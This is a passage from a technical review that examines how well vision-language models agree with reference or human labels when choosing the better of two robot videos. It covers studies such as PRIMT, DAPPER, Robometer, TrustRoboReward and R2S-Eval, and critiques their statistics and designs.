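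This also weakens the main results, because their rows mix scores from different prompts. Gemini's 82% on Straighten Rope matches only its score with the direct prompt, while its 70% on Pass Water and 87% on Soccer match only its scores with the describe-first prompt. With the direct prompt, it would have scored 58% on Pass Water, and the claim that it reached 70% on every task would be false. Choosing the best of several prompts on the same 100 pairs also inflates a score. If a model's true rate were 60% under each of five prompts and the errors were independent across prompts, the highest of the five scores would average about 66%.

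### Three labellers and the policies they produced

Chen and colleagues trained policies on labels from three of the models (Gemini-2.0-Flash, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision) and kept everything else in the training the same. Their results therefore give some evidence about whether a better labeller produces a better policy, which the agreement figures alone could not provide.

Policies trained with Gemini's labels succeeded every time on all six robot and control tasks. Those trained with MiniCPM's labels had a 67% success rate on Pass Water and 100% on the other five tasks. Those trained with Phi's labels had 67% on CartPole, 33% on Pass Water and 100% on the other four. The best labeller produced the best policies, but success rates differed on only two tasks. Each figure averages three training runs, so 67% probably means that one run failed.

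The success rates are also generous, because Chen and colleagues took them from the best-performing saved version, or checkpoint, of the policy in each run. A policy that learned the task briefly and then lost it would still count as a success. Three of the tasks were easy by this measure, since policies rewarded only by CLIP's similarity scores also reached 100% on CartPole, Straighten Rope and Soccer.

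Some policies succeeded even though the model's labels agreed poorly with the reference labels. According to the paper, MiniCPM used the direct prompt after the prompt comparison, and with that prompt it agreed with the reference on 50% of CartPole pairs and 54% of Sweep Into pairs. Policies trained with its labels still reached 100% success on both tasks. The training pairs may have been easier than the test pairs, or the reference labels may have been poor. Producing one good checkpoint also may not require accurate labels. The paper doesn't give enough information to choose between these explanations.

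### Newer models as pairwise judges

The models in this test were old when the paper came out in July 2026. Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and GPT-4.1-nano dates from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, appear to have no published agreement rate for choosing between two recorded robot clips.

In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had somewhat older or smaller models compare two videos of robots attempting the same task. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched human-annotated labels 82.4% of the time. The labels included ties as a third answer, so random guessing would score about 33%. On the same test, the open models Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.8% and 52.8% without extra training. After training on labels from GPT-5-mini, the 4B model scored about the same as GPT-5-mini, which suggests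 that its low score was not because it was too small for the task.

The same paper compares Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human experts, but it charts the results as rank correlations, which can't be converted into the share of pairs on which a model and a person agreed. Two other studies also check pairwise choices on robot recordings. *Robometer* (2026) shows GPT-5-mini only the final frames, and *R2S-Eval* (2026) compares a VLM's choices between whole videos with human judgments.

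*RoboAlign-R1* (2026) reports 73.8% pairwise accuracy for GPT-4.1 and less than 63% for open models without extra training. The videos it used came from world models, which generate footage of what a robot might do. Some of the errors concern whether the footage is physically plausible, which isn't a problem with recordings of real attempts.

Tests of the most capable models have used scores instead of preference labels. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro rated the outcome of robot videos on a five-point scale and was off by 0.85 points on average. In *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon described each video and then scored the robot's progress. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, measured how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.734 and GPT-6 Astra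 0.714.

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.734 would mean that the scores ordered about 87% of pairs correctly, because tau would be the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly. This estimate is for clips scored separately, and the same model could do better or worse when it sees both clips at once. Comparison worked better than scoring in RL-VLM-F's experiments with Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, but those models are much older, and Memmel and colleagues designed their prompts to make scores more reliable.

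## How PRIMT tested model labels against human experts, and what is known for locomotion

RL-VLM-F checked a VLM's labels against a simulator's reward, and VLM-AR3L used reference labels of unexplained origin. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, instead used the judgments of human experts in one of their tests. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote RL-VLM-F.)

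PRIMT gets its preference labels from two models, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One is a VLM that receives a sequence of still frames from each clip, about 10 to 20 in the Meta-World tasks. Software picks frames where the robot nearly stops, changes its motion abruptly or begins a new phase, and adds the first and last frames. The other is a language model that receives no images, only lists of numbers for each clip, such as the gripper's position, how far it is open and where the object is.

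Each judge answers several times, with the two clips in shuffled order, and its most common answer becomes its label. If the judges disagree, weighted rules favour the VLM when the clips look very different, and the language model when the motion differs more over time. The rules also account for each judge's confidence. The test with human experts was meant to show that these rules make sense.

### Agreement with experts on Button Press

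The test used 200 pairs of clips from Button Press, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm pushes a button. The researchers divided the pairs into 20 groups by how different the two clips looked, and counted how often the VLM matched the experts in each group. To measure this difference, they used CLIP to turn each frame into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between the two clips' lists.

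The VLM generally agreed with the experts more often when the two clips looked more different. RL-VLM-F had found a similar rise in agreement as the gap in progress grew, but a visual difference is not the same as a difference in progress. If the arm drifts left in one clip and right in the other, the clips look quite different even though neither robot gets near the button. A successful press and a near miss can look almost identical because the button moves only a little.

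The PRIMT paper charts the agreement rates but doesn't state them in the text. It also doesn't state how many experts took part, what instructions they had, or whether more than one of them labelled each pair. Its authors answered in the conference's checklist that the work involved no research with human subjects. They may have labelled the clips themselves, or they may not have counted expert labelling as such research.

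These omissions limit what the test can show. Even with an exact agreement rate, a reader couldn't tell whether the VLM matched the experts as often as they matched each other, because the paper reports no agreement between experts. Agreement also depends on the instructions. An expert told to judge only whether the robot pressed the button will call two successful presses equal, while one told to consider smooth motion as well will prefer the smoother one. And if the people who wrote the VLM's prompt also labelled the clips, its labels may have matched theirs more often than they would match an outsider's.

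The groups were also small, averaging ten pairs each. If the VLM's true agreement rate in a group were 80%, the standard error would be about 13 points, so a result anywhere from 55% to 100% would be unsurprising. The overall rise across 20 groups is better evidence than the result for any single group.

### The judge that reads numbers

For the language model, the researchers grouped the same 200 pairs by a different measure, the difference in unsteadiness between the two motions. Unsteadiness is how much the robot's rate of change varies from one step to the next. If a gripper moves through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, it advances by the same amount each time, so its unsteadiness is 0. If it moves through 1, 3, 2 and 4, it advances by 2, goes back by 1 and advances by 2 again. The rate changes by 3 each time, so the unsteadiness is 3. The researchers calculated this for all the numbers that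 describe the robot's state and actions, averaged the result over each clip, and took the difference between the two clips.

The language model generally agreed with the experts more often as this difference grew. PRIMT concludes that the VLM is better at judging spatial differences and the language model at judging differences over time, and that this justifies the rules for settling disagreements.

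But the test supports only part of this conclusion. The paper charts the VLM's agreement only against visual difference, and the language model's only against temporal difference. Pairs that look very different may be easier for both judges. Suppose the VLM is right on 60% of similar-looking pairs and 80% of very different-looking ones, but the language model is right on 90% of the very different-looking ones. The VLM's chart would show the same kind of rise, yet favouring the VLM on those pairs would usually be a mistake. To justify the rules, the researchers would need to show which judge is right more often when the two disagree.

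### Four pairs of clips from Door Open

The PRIMT paper illustrates the judges' weaknesses with four pairs from Door Open, a task in which the robot pulls a door open by its handle.

In one pair of clips, both robots fail to open the door. The VLM abstains because the frames look similar. The language model picks the first clip because the gripper's coordinates move steadily towards the handle only in that clip. If only opening the door matters, the clips are tied and abstaining is correct. But the difference is useful for training, since a robot that heads for the handle is closer to learning the task.

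In another pair, both robots open the door, but one hesitates and drifts backwards slightly on the way. The language model picks the smoother attempt, but the similar frames mislead the VLM. The difference is hard to see in stills because a frame taken during a pause can look just like one taken during movement.

The VLM does better on the other two pairs. In one, the second robot puts its gripper on the hinge side of the door instead of on the handle. The VLM detects the bad grasp, but the language model rates the clips as equal. The coordinates differ only slightly, and the language model would have to infer from them which part of the door the gripper is touching.

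In the last pair, only one robot opens the door. The VLM identifies this correctly, but the language model classifies both attempts as successful. This error is more surprising because the language model's input includes the object's coordinates, which should change when the door moves.

These examples show that the VLM can abstain even when two failed attempts really differ, and many pairs early in training consist of two failed attempts. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

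### Label quality during training

The researchers measured label quality during training against oracle labels, which are based on the benchmark's own reward, rather than against human labels. The paper charts the shares of correct, incorrect and undecided labels for PRIMT, three versions of it with parts removed, and RL-VLM-F. The researchers gave this version of RL-VLM-F the same frames as PRIMT and a nearly identical prompt, so its results show roughly what the VLM can do without the language model.

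Two of the paper's eight tasks involve locomotion. In Hopper Stand, a one-legged robot has to stay upright, and in Walker Walk, a two-legged robot has to walk forward at a target speed. The paper reports that PRIMT's labels were consistently more accurate than RL-VLM-F's and less often undecided. It doesn't give percentages in the text, so we can't compare its results numerically with the agreement rates for Gemini-2.0-Flash or the other models in VLM-AR3L.

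PRIMT also had easier pairs to judge. It begins training with clips from programs that a language model wrote to attempt the task. Even when these attempts fail, the robot usually does something purposeful, such as reaching for the button, so a judge can easily prefer them to the random movements of an untrained policy. Without these clips, PRIMT left more pairs undecided. Its advantage over RL-VLM-F therefore comes partly from easier pairs and not only from combining two judges.

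The oracle could also reward things that the VLM had no way to judge. PRIMT's prompts give the goal for Walker Walk as "to control a planar bipedal walker to move forward with a target velocity", but they don't specify that velocity. A VLM can detect that a robot is upright and probably that it is moving forward, but it can't determine which of two walkers is closer to an unstated speed.

### People and GPT-5 judging a walking robot

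No published study appears to compare a VLM's choices with human choices on the same pairs of walking or running clips. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested both people and OpenAI's GPT-5 on simulated clips of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, but compared each only with a computed answer.

Five people each judged the same 105 pairs. They saw a reference video of the desired posture above the two clips and chose the clip that was closer to it, or answered "can't decide". They had instructions to consider only the height and tilt of the robot's body and to ignore its gait. The correct answer was the clip with the smaller posture error:

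error = (|height − 45| / 40 + |tilt| / 20) / √2

Height is in centimetres and tilt in degrees, and the target is a level body at 45 cm. A robot in the target posture has an error of 0, and one that is 16 cm too high and tilted by 4 degrees has an error of 0.42. When the errors of two clips differed by more than 0.4, as in this example, everyone could choose between them. For the smallest differences, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time for every size of difference, and always right when the errors differed by more than 0.3.

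Some of the participants' mistakes may be differences of opinion. Under the formula, a level robot that is 8 cm too tall has the same error as a robot at the right height tilted by 4 degrees, although the two look different. The participants could decide for themselves how much weight to give height and tilt, but the formula always weights them equally.

GPT-5 received only three frames from each three-second video, with the robot's body marked in red, and had to estimate the body's height and tilt in each frame. Kadokawa and colleagues prompted it to run a statistical test on these estimates and to answer "can't decide" if it found no significant difference. They tried two ways of choosing pairs, with five training runs for each.

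| Source of the pairs | Undecided | Correct labels | Lowest posture error of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips from the same policy | 46.9% | 61.9% | 0.318 |
| Clips from different policies, selected to be easy to tell apart | 23.6% | 84.7% | 0.005 |

Both rows used the same model and prompt, so the 23-point difference comes from the pairs. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points. With only five runs each, the true difference could be anything from a few points to about 40.

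The accuracy figures appear to leave out undecided pairs. If those counted as misses, GPT-5 would have been right on roughly 33% of the pairs from a single policy and 65% of the others.

The paper attributes the poor labels to overconfidence and says that VLMs tend not to answer "can't decide". But GPT-5 left almost half of the pairs from a single policy undecided. The statistical test is a likely reason, because with only three frames per clip, two averages have to differ by about 1.7 times the typical variation between frames to pass it. The prompt may have fixed the overconfidence, but the remaining labels were still often wrong.

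The policies trained with better labels performed much better. For a level robot, an error of 0.318 means its body is about 18 cm too high or too low, while 0.005 means about 3 mm. Label accuracy can't account for the whole difference, since training on clips from different policies also gives the reward model more varied examples.

People were right more than 80% of the time even on the hardest pairs, but this doesn't establish that they are better than GPT-5 at this task. They judged a fixed set of pairs and watched full videos, while GPT-5 judged pairs that came up in training and saw three frames of each clip. A fair comparison would give both the same pairs and, ideally, also test GPT-5 with more frames.

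### What still frames leave out of a gait

Height and tilt are visible in a single image, so GPT-5's 84.7% doesn't show that it can judge how a robot walks. Kadokawa and colleagues describe a trot partly by its timing. Each leg repeats its step every half second, diagonally opposite legs move together, and the two diagonal pairs are half a cycle apart. A still image can show that two diagonal feet are off the ground, but not how long they stay up or when the other two lift.

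More frames don't help if they come at the wrong times. GPT-5's frames were one second apart. If a robot's gait repeated every half second, its legs would be in the same position in every frame. A robot stepping twice as fast could produce the same three images. The spacing didn't matter much in this test because the judges were supposed to ignore gait, but frames spaced this way would be nearly useless for judging rhythm.

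PRIMT picks frames at notable moments instead of at regular intervals, so a slow walker and a fast one can produce similar sets of images if they go through the same poses. A VLM would need each frame's timestamp to work out the speed.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAPL* that VLMs struggle with goals such as matching a precise speed, particularly when they see only single frames. In their method, a language model compares clips separately on speed, stability and smoothness, using the robot's recorded states instead of images. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem, but it gives no evidence about how well VLMs judge gaits.

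A model that scores videos can also miss large differences between policies. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to rate how well simulated robots followed instructions such as "walk forward with a trot gait". On the trot task, the model gave 4.67 out of 5 to the policy trained with ROOT and 4.61 to one trained with an older method, Language2Reward. But on a measure computed from the simulator, the same policies scored 86.8% and 9.8%. This measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so one very low score makes the result low. The Language2Reward policy may have produced what looked like a good trot, but at the wrong speed.

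People also compared videos from ROOT with videos from competing methods, and preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of comparisons. This measures how much people liked the policies, not how often the model agreed with people's preferences. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters ranked three methods for generating videos of four-legged robots in the same order on all three criteria, including how natural the motion looked. However, two unrelated rankings of three methods would match on any one criterion a sixth of the time, and the videos were generated, not recorded from a robot.

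### Jerky walking and higher scores

In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found a possible systematic error in how VLMs judge walking. Four models (two versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the aesthetic quality of clips of a simulated humanoid. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with more joint acceleration, meaning jerkier movement. The average correlation was 0.66, from about 100 clips per model.

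If scores and acceleration both followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that the jerkier clip in a random pair gets the higher score about 73% of the time. A researcher who wanted smooth walking and used these scores to label pairs would mislabel that share of them, and more labels wouldn't help because the error is systematic.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from videos of people to associate large limb movements with confident walking. They also point out that a still frame can't show acceleration. Measuring it from images takes at least three closely spaced frames, and the clips they used for scoring during training had only 12 frames. The robot's episodes lasted about two seconds on average, so 12 frames spread over a whole episode would be roughly a sixth of a second apart, which is too sparse to show a rapid tremor.

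However, the models were scoring how good the walking looked rather than how smooth it was. A robot that barely moves its legs can have low joint acceleration and still walk badly. The paper's smoother policies worked partly by keeping many joints nearly still, and a person might also prefer a livelier gait. Fu and colleagues suggest this by comparing the models' preference to people's taste for action in sports videos, but they report no human labels for these clips. The correlation therefore shows that these scores are a poor guide to smoothness, but not that people would have ranked the clips differently.

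## How a general model judged real-robot recordings in Robometer's test

Recordings of real robots are usually harder to judge than simulated clips, because the table is often cluttered and the arm can hide the object. RL-VLM-F made the arm transparent in some tasks so that it wouldn't block the view. *Robometer*, which presents a model trained to score and compare robot videos, tested a general-purpose VLM on real recordings with the arm in view. The VLM was an August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini, and it was shown only the last frame of each recording.

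GPT-5 mini agreed with the reference on an average of 55.5% of pairs in which two attempts at the same task differed in quality. Random guessing would get 50%. The model did better, at 65.1%, when choosing which of two recordings belonged to a given task.

### Where the quality labels came from

The recordings come in six collections from the University of Southern California (USC), MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas (UTD). The robots range from a Franka, a common research arm, to a pair of small Koch arms. They fold towels, unzip pencil cases and put bread in an oven. The researchers kept all six collections out of Robometer's training data.

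Each recording counts as a success, a failure or a suboptimal attempt, which makes some progress but doesn't finish the task. The people who collected the data appear to have assigned these labels, since the researchers describe gathering attempts of each quality and mention no separate raters. The reference is therefore a human judgment of each recording on its own, and nobody seems to have compared two recordings and chosen the better one.

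This is probably reliable for a success paired with a failure, but less so for a suboptimal attempt paired with a failure. In one suboptimal recording, the robot carries a marker to a pen holder and then drops it. A robot that never got near the holder would also leave the marker outside it. The attempt that made more progress ranks higher in the reference, but the last frames of the two recordings might look the same.

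### Agreement in the six collections

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model matched the reference.

| Collection | Recordings | Quality pairs, GPT-5 mini | Quality pairs, Robometer | Task pairs, GPT-5 mini | Task pairs, Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 24 | 52.1 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| USC Koch | 150 | 54.4 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| USC Trossen | 27 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 64.0 | 99.0 |
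| USC xArm | 36 | 48.6 | 88.9 | 73.3 | 98.2 |
| MIT Franka | 304 | 54.4 | 85.4 | 55.3 | 98.4 |
| UTD SO-101 | 30 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 55.5 | 82.5 | 65.1 | 97.6 |

The researchers report sampling 500 comparisons from each collection for each test, but 52.1%, 66.7% and 56.7% can't come from exactly 500 pairs, because every result would then be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points.

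USC Franka probably supplied only 48 pairs, far fewer than 500. It has 24 recordings of four tasks, with at least two recordings of each quality for each task, so every task must have exactly two successes, two suboptimal attempts and two failures. Each task's six recordings make 12 pairs of different quality, so the four tasks make 48. The reported scores fit that total, since GPT-5 mini's 52.1% is 25 out of 48 and Robometer's 75.0% is 36 out of 48.

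With 48 pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-5 mini's 52.1% runs from about 38% to 66%. This interval is too narrow, because each recording appears in several pairs, so one misleading last frame can cause several errors. The xArm and SO-101 results are also consistent with small numbers of pairs, 72 and 60. The spread in GPT-5 mini's quality results, from 48.6% to 66.7%, may therefore reflect little more than chance.

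The Koch and MIT results are consistent with samples of 500 pairs each, which would narrow the margin of error to about 4 points. GPT-5 mini scored 54.4% on both, barely better than guessing.

On the task pairs, GPT-5 mini's six results are all possible with 150 pairs per collection, but several of Robometer's are possible with 500 and not with 150, so the two models apparently didn't judge the same set of pairs. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small enough to show that GPT-5 mini did better than chance on four of the collections. It may have done no better than chance on the Koch and MIT recordings.

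GPT-5 mini could also abstain, and the researchers don't explain how they scored abstentions. They define accuracy as the fraction of comparisons in which the predicted order matches the reference, so an abstention would most naturally count as a miss. The score of 25 out of 48 on USC Franka supports this reading, because dropping those pairs would have left fewer than 48.

If abstentions were counted as misses, the low scores may understate how accurate GPT-5 mini was when it did give a label. For example, if it abstained on 20% of the quality pairs, it would have been right on 69% of the rest.

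### Judging quality and telling tasks apart

In a quality pair, both robots attempt the same task, usually with the same objects. The judge must determine how far each robot got, which can depend on a small detail such as whether a towel is fully folded.

In a task pair, the two recordings have different instructions, and the judge receives only one of those instructions. If the instruction is to fold a towel and the other recording shows a robot putting a plate on a sink, the judge only has to recognise the towel-folding, not assess how neat the fold is. The reference label is also more certain, because it depends on which instruction belongs to which recording and not on anyone's opinion of the attempt.

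A judge can therefore be good at telling tasks apart but poor at determining which of two policies folds towels better. Robometer itself reached 97.6% on task pairs but only 82.5% on quality pairs. Recognising the task is still useful in a cluttered scene, where a robot might competently handle the wrong object.

In both tests, the last frame may not show whether the robot did the task correctly. A pot of beans may look much the same whether or not the robot has stirred it. One of the MIT tasks is to move a computer mouse while avoiding another object, and the final frame doesn't show the path the mouse took. For task pairs, the frames may also show the same table and objects, so the only clue is how the objects are arranged.

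Another experiment suggests that missing frames weren't the whole problem. The researchers used GPT-5 mini's estimates of progress during each recording to detect failures in 100 MIT recordings, counting suboptimal attempts as failures. This method never labeled a success as a failure, but it caught only 20% of the failures. A model that rates failed attempts too highly may not prefer successful ones when comparing the two. The share of failures caught varied widely by task, from 80% for moving a mouse to 9% for stirring a pot and none for pulling out a tissue.

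### What the gap to the trained model includes

Robometer reports an advantage over GPT-5 mini of 27.0% on quality pairs and 32.4% on task pairs, both in percentage points. On quality pairs, Robometer averages 82.5 and GPT-5 mini 55.5. On task pairs, the averages are 97.6 and 65.1, a difference of 32.5, which matches the reported 32.4 allowing for rounding. As relative increases, both advantages would be about 50%.

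Robometer had several advantages over GPT-5 mini, and this comparison can't separate their effects. It receives eight frames from each recording, while GPT-5 mini receives one. It was also trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. These included pairs of successful and failed attempts at one task, and pairs of recordings from different tasks with a single instruction, so its training covered both kinds of question in the test. Robometer also always has to choose a recording, so it can't lose points by abstaining.

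Robometer's base model is unlikely to explain the gap. It is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that, without extra training, does much worse than GPT-5 mini at comparing robot videos.

The prompt may have lowered GPT-5 mini's score. Robometer combines RL-VLM-F's two prompts into one that calls for a single-line reply with no written comparison. In VLM-AR3L, changing the prompt moved some models' agreement by more than 20 points on a single task, so GPT-5 mini might do better than 55.5% on last frames with a different prompt.

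Two further tests would help to explain the gap. One would give GPT-5 mini the same eight frames as Robometer, and the other would give Robometer only the last frame. The paper includes something close to the first. For a method called GVL, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini frames from throughout each recording, in shuffled order, and asked it to estimate the progress in each frame. They then checked how well its final scores ranked the successes, suboptimal attempts and failures. Kendall's tau was 0.20, which means the scores put about 60% of pairs in the right order if each tie counts as half. By the same conversion, Robometer's tau of 0.64 is equivalent to 82%, almost exactly its result in the direct comparison.

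So seeing more of the recording helped GPT-5 mini only a little, if at all. But GVL asks for scores instead of a choice, and its shuffling hides the order of events. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's scores and choices were consistent on only 68% of pairs, averaged over comparisons of robot videos and comparisons of written answers about videos.

### The same model with both videos

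GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels 82.4% of the time in the test by Wang and colleagues, where it saw both videos. That is about 27 points higher than its agreement on Robometer's quality pairs, a difference as large as the gap between GPT-5 mini and the trained Robometer model.

The videos come from RoboReward's test data, which covers 23 robot datasets. The reported percentages are consistent with 672 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 3 points. Under the prompt, the model must describe the second video before the first, a step meant to reduce position bias. It must then judge mainly by the final outcome and consider smoothness and efficiency only if the outcomes are similar.

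More frames probably contributed to the higher score, but the pairs may also have been easier. Some of RoboReward's "failures" are successful recordings paired with a different instruction. If the test pairs include these, GPT-5 mini could get some of them right just by recognizing that the robot was doing another task. The reference labels also differ, since people annotated this test set after the recordings were made. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it's unclear how close 82.4% is to human-level agreement.

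Ties also complicate the comparison. A model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the human label, so the model is wrong if it answers "tie" when the annotators preferred one video or picks a video when they called a tie. The prompt permits a tie only when the model can't identify any meaningful difference, so a tie can mean either that the videos are equally good or that the model can't tell which is better. In Robometer's quality test, however, every pair had a better recording, so declining to choose could never be correct.

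The paper doesn't report how many of the reference labels were ties, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret. If 60% were ties, a model that always answered "tie" would score higher than both the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B (55.8%) and the larger Qwen3-VL-8B (52.8%). The 3-point difference between the two Qwen models is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the larger one is worse.

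Agreement also depends on how the researchers turn a model's output into a label. TrustJudge, a method that combines the probabilities of a model's possible answers, raised the untrained 4B model's agreement from 55.8% to 61.3%.

The results probably vary between datasets as well. Wang and colleagues give per-dataset figures only as a combined score, which also includes ratings of single videos and questions about what the videos show. GPT-5 mini's combined score was 90% on one dataset from Austin but 64% on DROID, a large collection of recordings of Franka arms. The MIT recordings in the Robometer test used the same robot setup as DROID, and GPT-5 mini scored close to chance on them.

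### Training on comparisons

TrustRoboReward also gives some idea of how much training can help when every model sees the same videos. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on GPT-5 mini's labels, which included both scores and comparisons, brought it up to GPT-5 mini's own level of 82.4%. Training it on RoboReward's 1-to-5 scores alone raised it to only 58.3%. The 8B model gained more from RoboReward's scores, rising from 52.8% to 60.9%, but it reached 83.0% after training on GPT-5 mini's labels.

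This suggests that a small model needs practice at comparing robot videos, as well as experience with them, to compare them well. Robometer started from the same 4B model and had a lot of this practice, so training could plausibly account for much of its lead. But GPT-5 mini reached the same 82.4% with no extra training when it saw both videos in each pair, though on a different set of pairs. The 27-point gap can't be treated as the gain from training on robot data until someone gives GPT-5 mini both full recordings from Robometer's own test pairs and asks it to choose.

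## How R2S-Eval compared model choices with human votes

*R2S-Eval* is a September 2026 study from the robot maker Sharpa and three Chinese universities. Unlike Robometer and TrustRoboReward, it reports how often people agreed with each other on the pairs that the models judged. In each of two settings, three people and eight open VLMs chose the better video in the same 200 pairs. The study also ranked six robot policies from each VLM's choices, so its results show whether the models that agreed with people more often also produced better rankings.

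One setting is LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with 40 tasks. In the other, the researchers ran seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking two blocks or standing a fallen cup upright, both on a real two-armed robot and in a simulated copy. They trained one version of each policy on real recordings and another on simulated ones. The VLMs saw only videos from the simulation, but the researchers compared the resulting policy ranking with success rates on the real robot.

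### Two descriptions and a forced choice

The VLM processes each video separately, at ten frames a second, and describes it under four headings: smoothness, continuity, task success and control of force. A second prompt contains the descriptions of two videos, but not the videos, and requires a one-letter answer, A or B.

RL-VLM-F also bases its label on text alone, but its VLM sees both images when it writes the comparison. In R2S-Eval, the model never sees the two attempts side by side. If one description mentions a "short pause" and the other a "slight hesitation", the model has to choose between the attempts even though the descriptions don't show which robot stopped for longer.

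Neither the models nor the people could call a tie or abstain, so the agreement rate covers every pair, and random guessing would score 50%.

The human voters received almost the same instructions as the models, including the opening statement that they were experts and a warning not to "hallucinate". The comparison is fair because everyone applied the same criteria. But three of the four criteria concern how the robot moves, and the instructions don't say that finishing the task matters most. The voters might have chosen differently on some pairs if they had been asked only which robot did the job better.

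The description prompt could also cause a systematic error. It instructs the VLM to judge success only by what the robot visibly tries to do, and not to assume any further goals. A robot that neatly picks up the wrong object could then count as successful, although the VLM also receives the task name and may detect the mistake.

### Agreement by model

The table shows how often each model matched the majority vote of the three people and how closely its policy ranking matched the ranking by success rate. The second measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

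| Model | LIBERO, agreement (%) | LIBERO, rank correlation | Copy of real tasks, agreement (%) | Copy of real tasks, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 80.5 | 0.813 | 90.0 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.5 | 0.823 | 91.5 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.0 | 0.813 | 92.0 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B | 85.0 | 0.829 | 88.5 | 0.943 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 83.0 | 0.829 | 90.0 | 1.000 |
| Gemma3-4B | 78.0 | 0.829 | 92.0 | 0.943 |
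| Gemma3-12B | 84.0 | 0.829 | 93.0 | 0.943 |
| Gemma3-27B | 82.0 | 0.823 | 90.5 | 0.943 |
| Average | 82.9 | 0.823 | 90.9 | 0.957 |

The paper gives the average agreement on the copied tasks as 91.9%, but its eight figures average 90.9%.

With 200 pairs, the margin of error at 83% agreement is about 5 points either way. The difference between two models has a margin of about 7 points, if their errors are independent. On LIBERO, only the gap between Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma3-4B exceeds that, and they have the highest and lowest of eight scores, which makes a large gap between them more likely by chance. On the copied tasks, the range from 88.5% to 93.0% could be due to chance.

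The models also ranked differently on LIBERO and the copied tasks. Gemma3-4B had the lowest agreement on LIBERO but tied for second on the copied tasks, while LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B was second on LIBERO and last on the copied tasks. Larger models did better in the Qwen family on LIBERO, but not consistently in the other two families.

### Agreement among the three people

All three people chose the same video on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the pairs from the copied tasks. Otherwise, they must have split two to one, so one of the three possible pairings of people still agreed. Averaged over the three pairings, two people therefore agreed on 86% of the LIBERO pairs (78.5 + 21.5/3) and 87% of the pairs from the copied tasks.

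The models are scored against a majority vote, so it is fairer to compare them with a fourth person voting on the same pairs. How often that person would match the majority depends on how the disagreements are spread across the pairs. If all the LIBERO pairs were equally hard, the rate would be about 91%. If most pairs were obvious and people guessed on the rest, it would be about 86%. For the copied tasks, the same calculation gives 87% to 92%.

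By this standard, the models agreed with people on the copied tasks about as often as another person would have. On LIBERO, their average agreement of 82.9% was below the human range. Only Qwen3-VL-32B reached that range, though a few others may also be within it, given the margin of error.

This is the strongest evidence so far that general VLMs can come close to human agreement on robot videos, and it comes from fairly small open models. However, all the videos are simulated and show clean scenes from fixed cameras. GPT-5 mini scored close to chance on the cluttered real recordings in Robometer's test, though it saw only the last frame of each.

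### How easy the pairs were

On the real robot, three of the policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of trials and the other three in 2% to 7%. If the researchers had drawn pairs at random, a judge could have done well just by noticing which robot finished the task.

R2S-Eval balanced the human-labelled pairs so that a judge could not score highly just by recognising success. In each setting, 67 pairs show a success and a failure, 67 show two failures, and 66 show two successes. If people always preferred a success to a failure, a judge that recognised success and guessed on the other pairs would match about 67% of the votes. Every model did clearly better than that.

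The paper doesn't report agreement separately for each kind of pair, but its totals set a lower limit on agreement for pairs with the same outcome. Gemma3-4B matched the majority on 156 of the 200 LIBERO pairs. Even if those included all 67 pairs of a success and a failure, it matched at least 89 of the other 133, or 67%. The same calculation for the average model gives at least 74% on LIBERO and 86% on the copied tasks. So the models could often distinguish two attempts with the same outcome.

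The paper gives two examples of such pairs. In the first, both robots put a package of cream cheese in a basket, and the VLM prefers the one that grasps it on the first try over the one that misses and has to try again. In the second, both robots fail to take a block out of a box, and the VLM prefers the one that reaches in and tries to move the block over the one that only makes small back-and-forth movements.

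The second example also shows that a pair of failures can be very easy to judge, and the rankings suggest that many such pairs were. On the copied tasks, the simulated versions of Nora-Long and SmolVLA, two of the weak policies, succeeded in only 3.7% and 1.6% of trials, so nearly all the comparisons between them involved two failures. Yet the scores fitted to the VLMs' choices imply that each model preferred SmolVLA at most 5% of the time. SmolVLA's failures must have had an obvious feature that all eight models detected. The paper describes failures in which the robot shakes almost in place, which would be consistent with this, but it doesn't link them to a particular policy.

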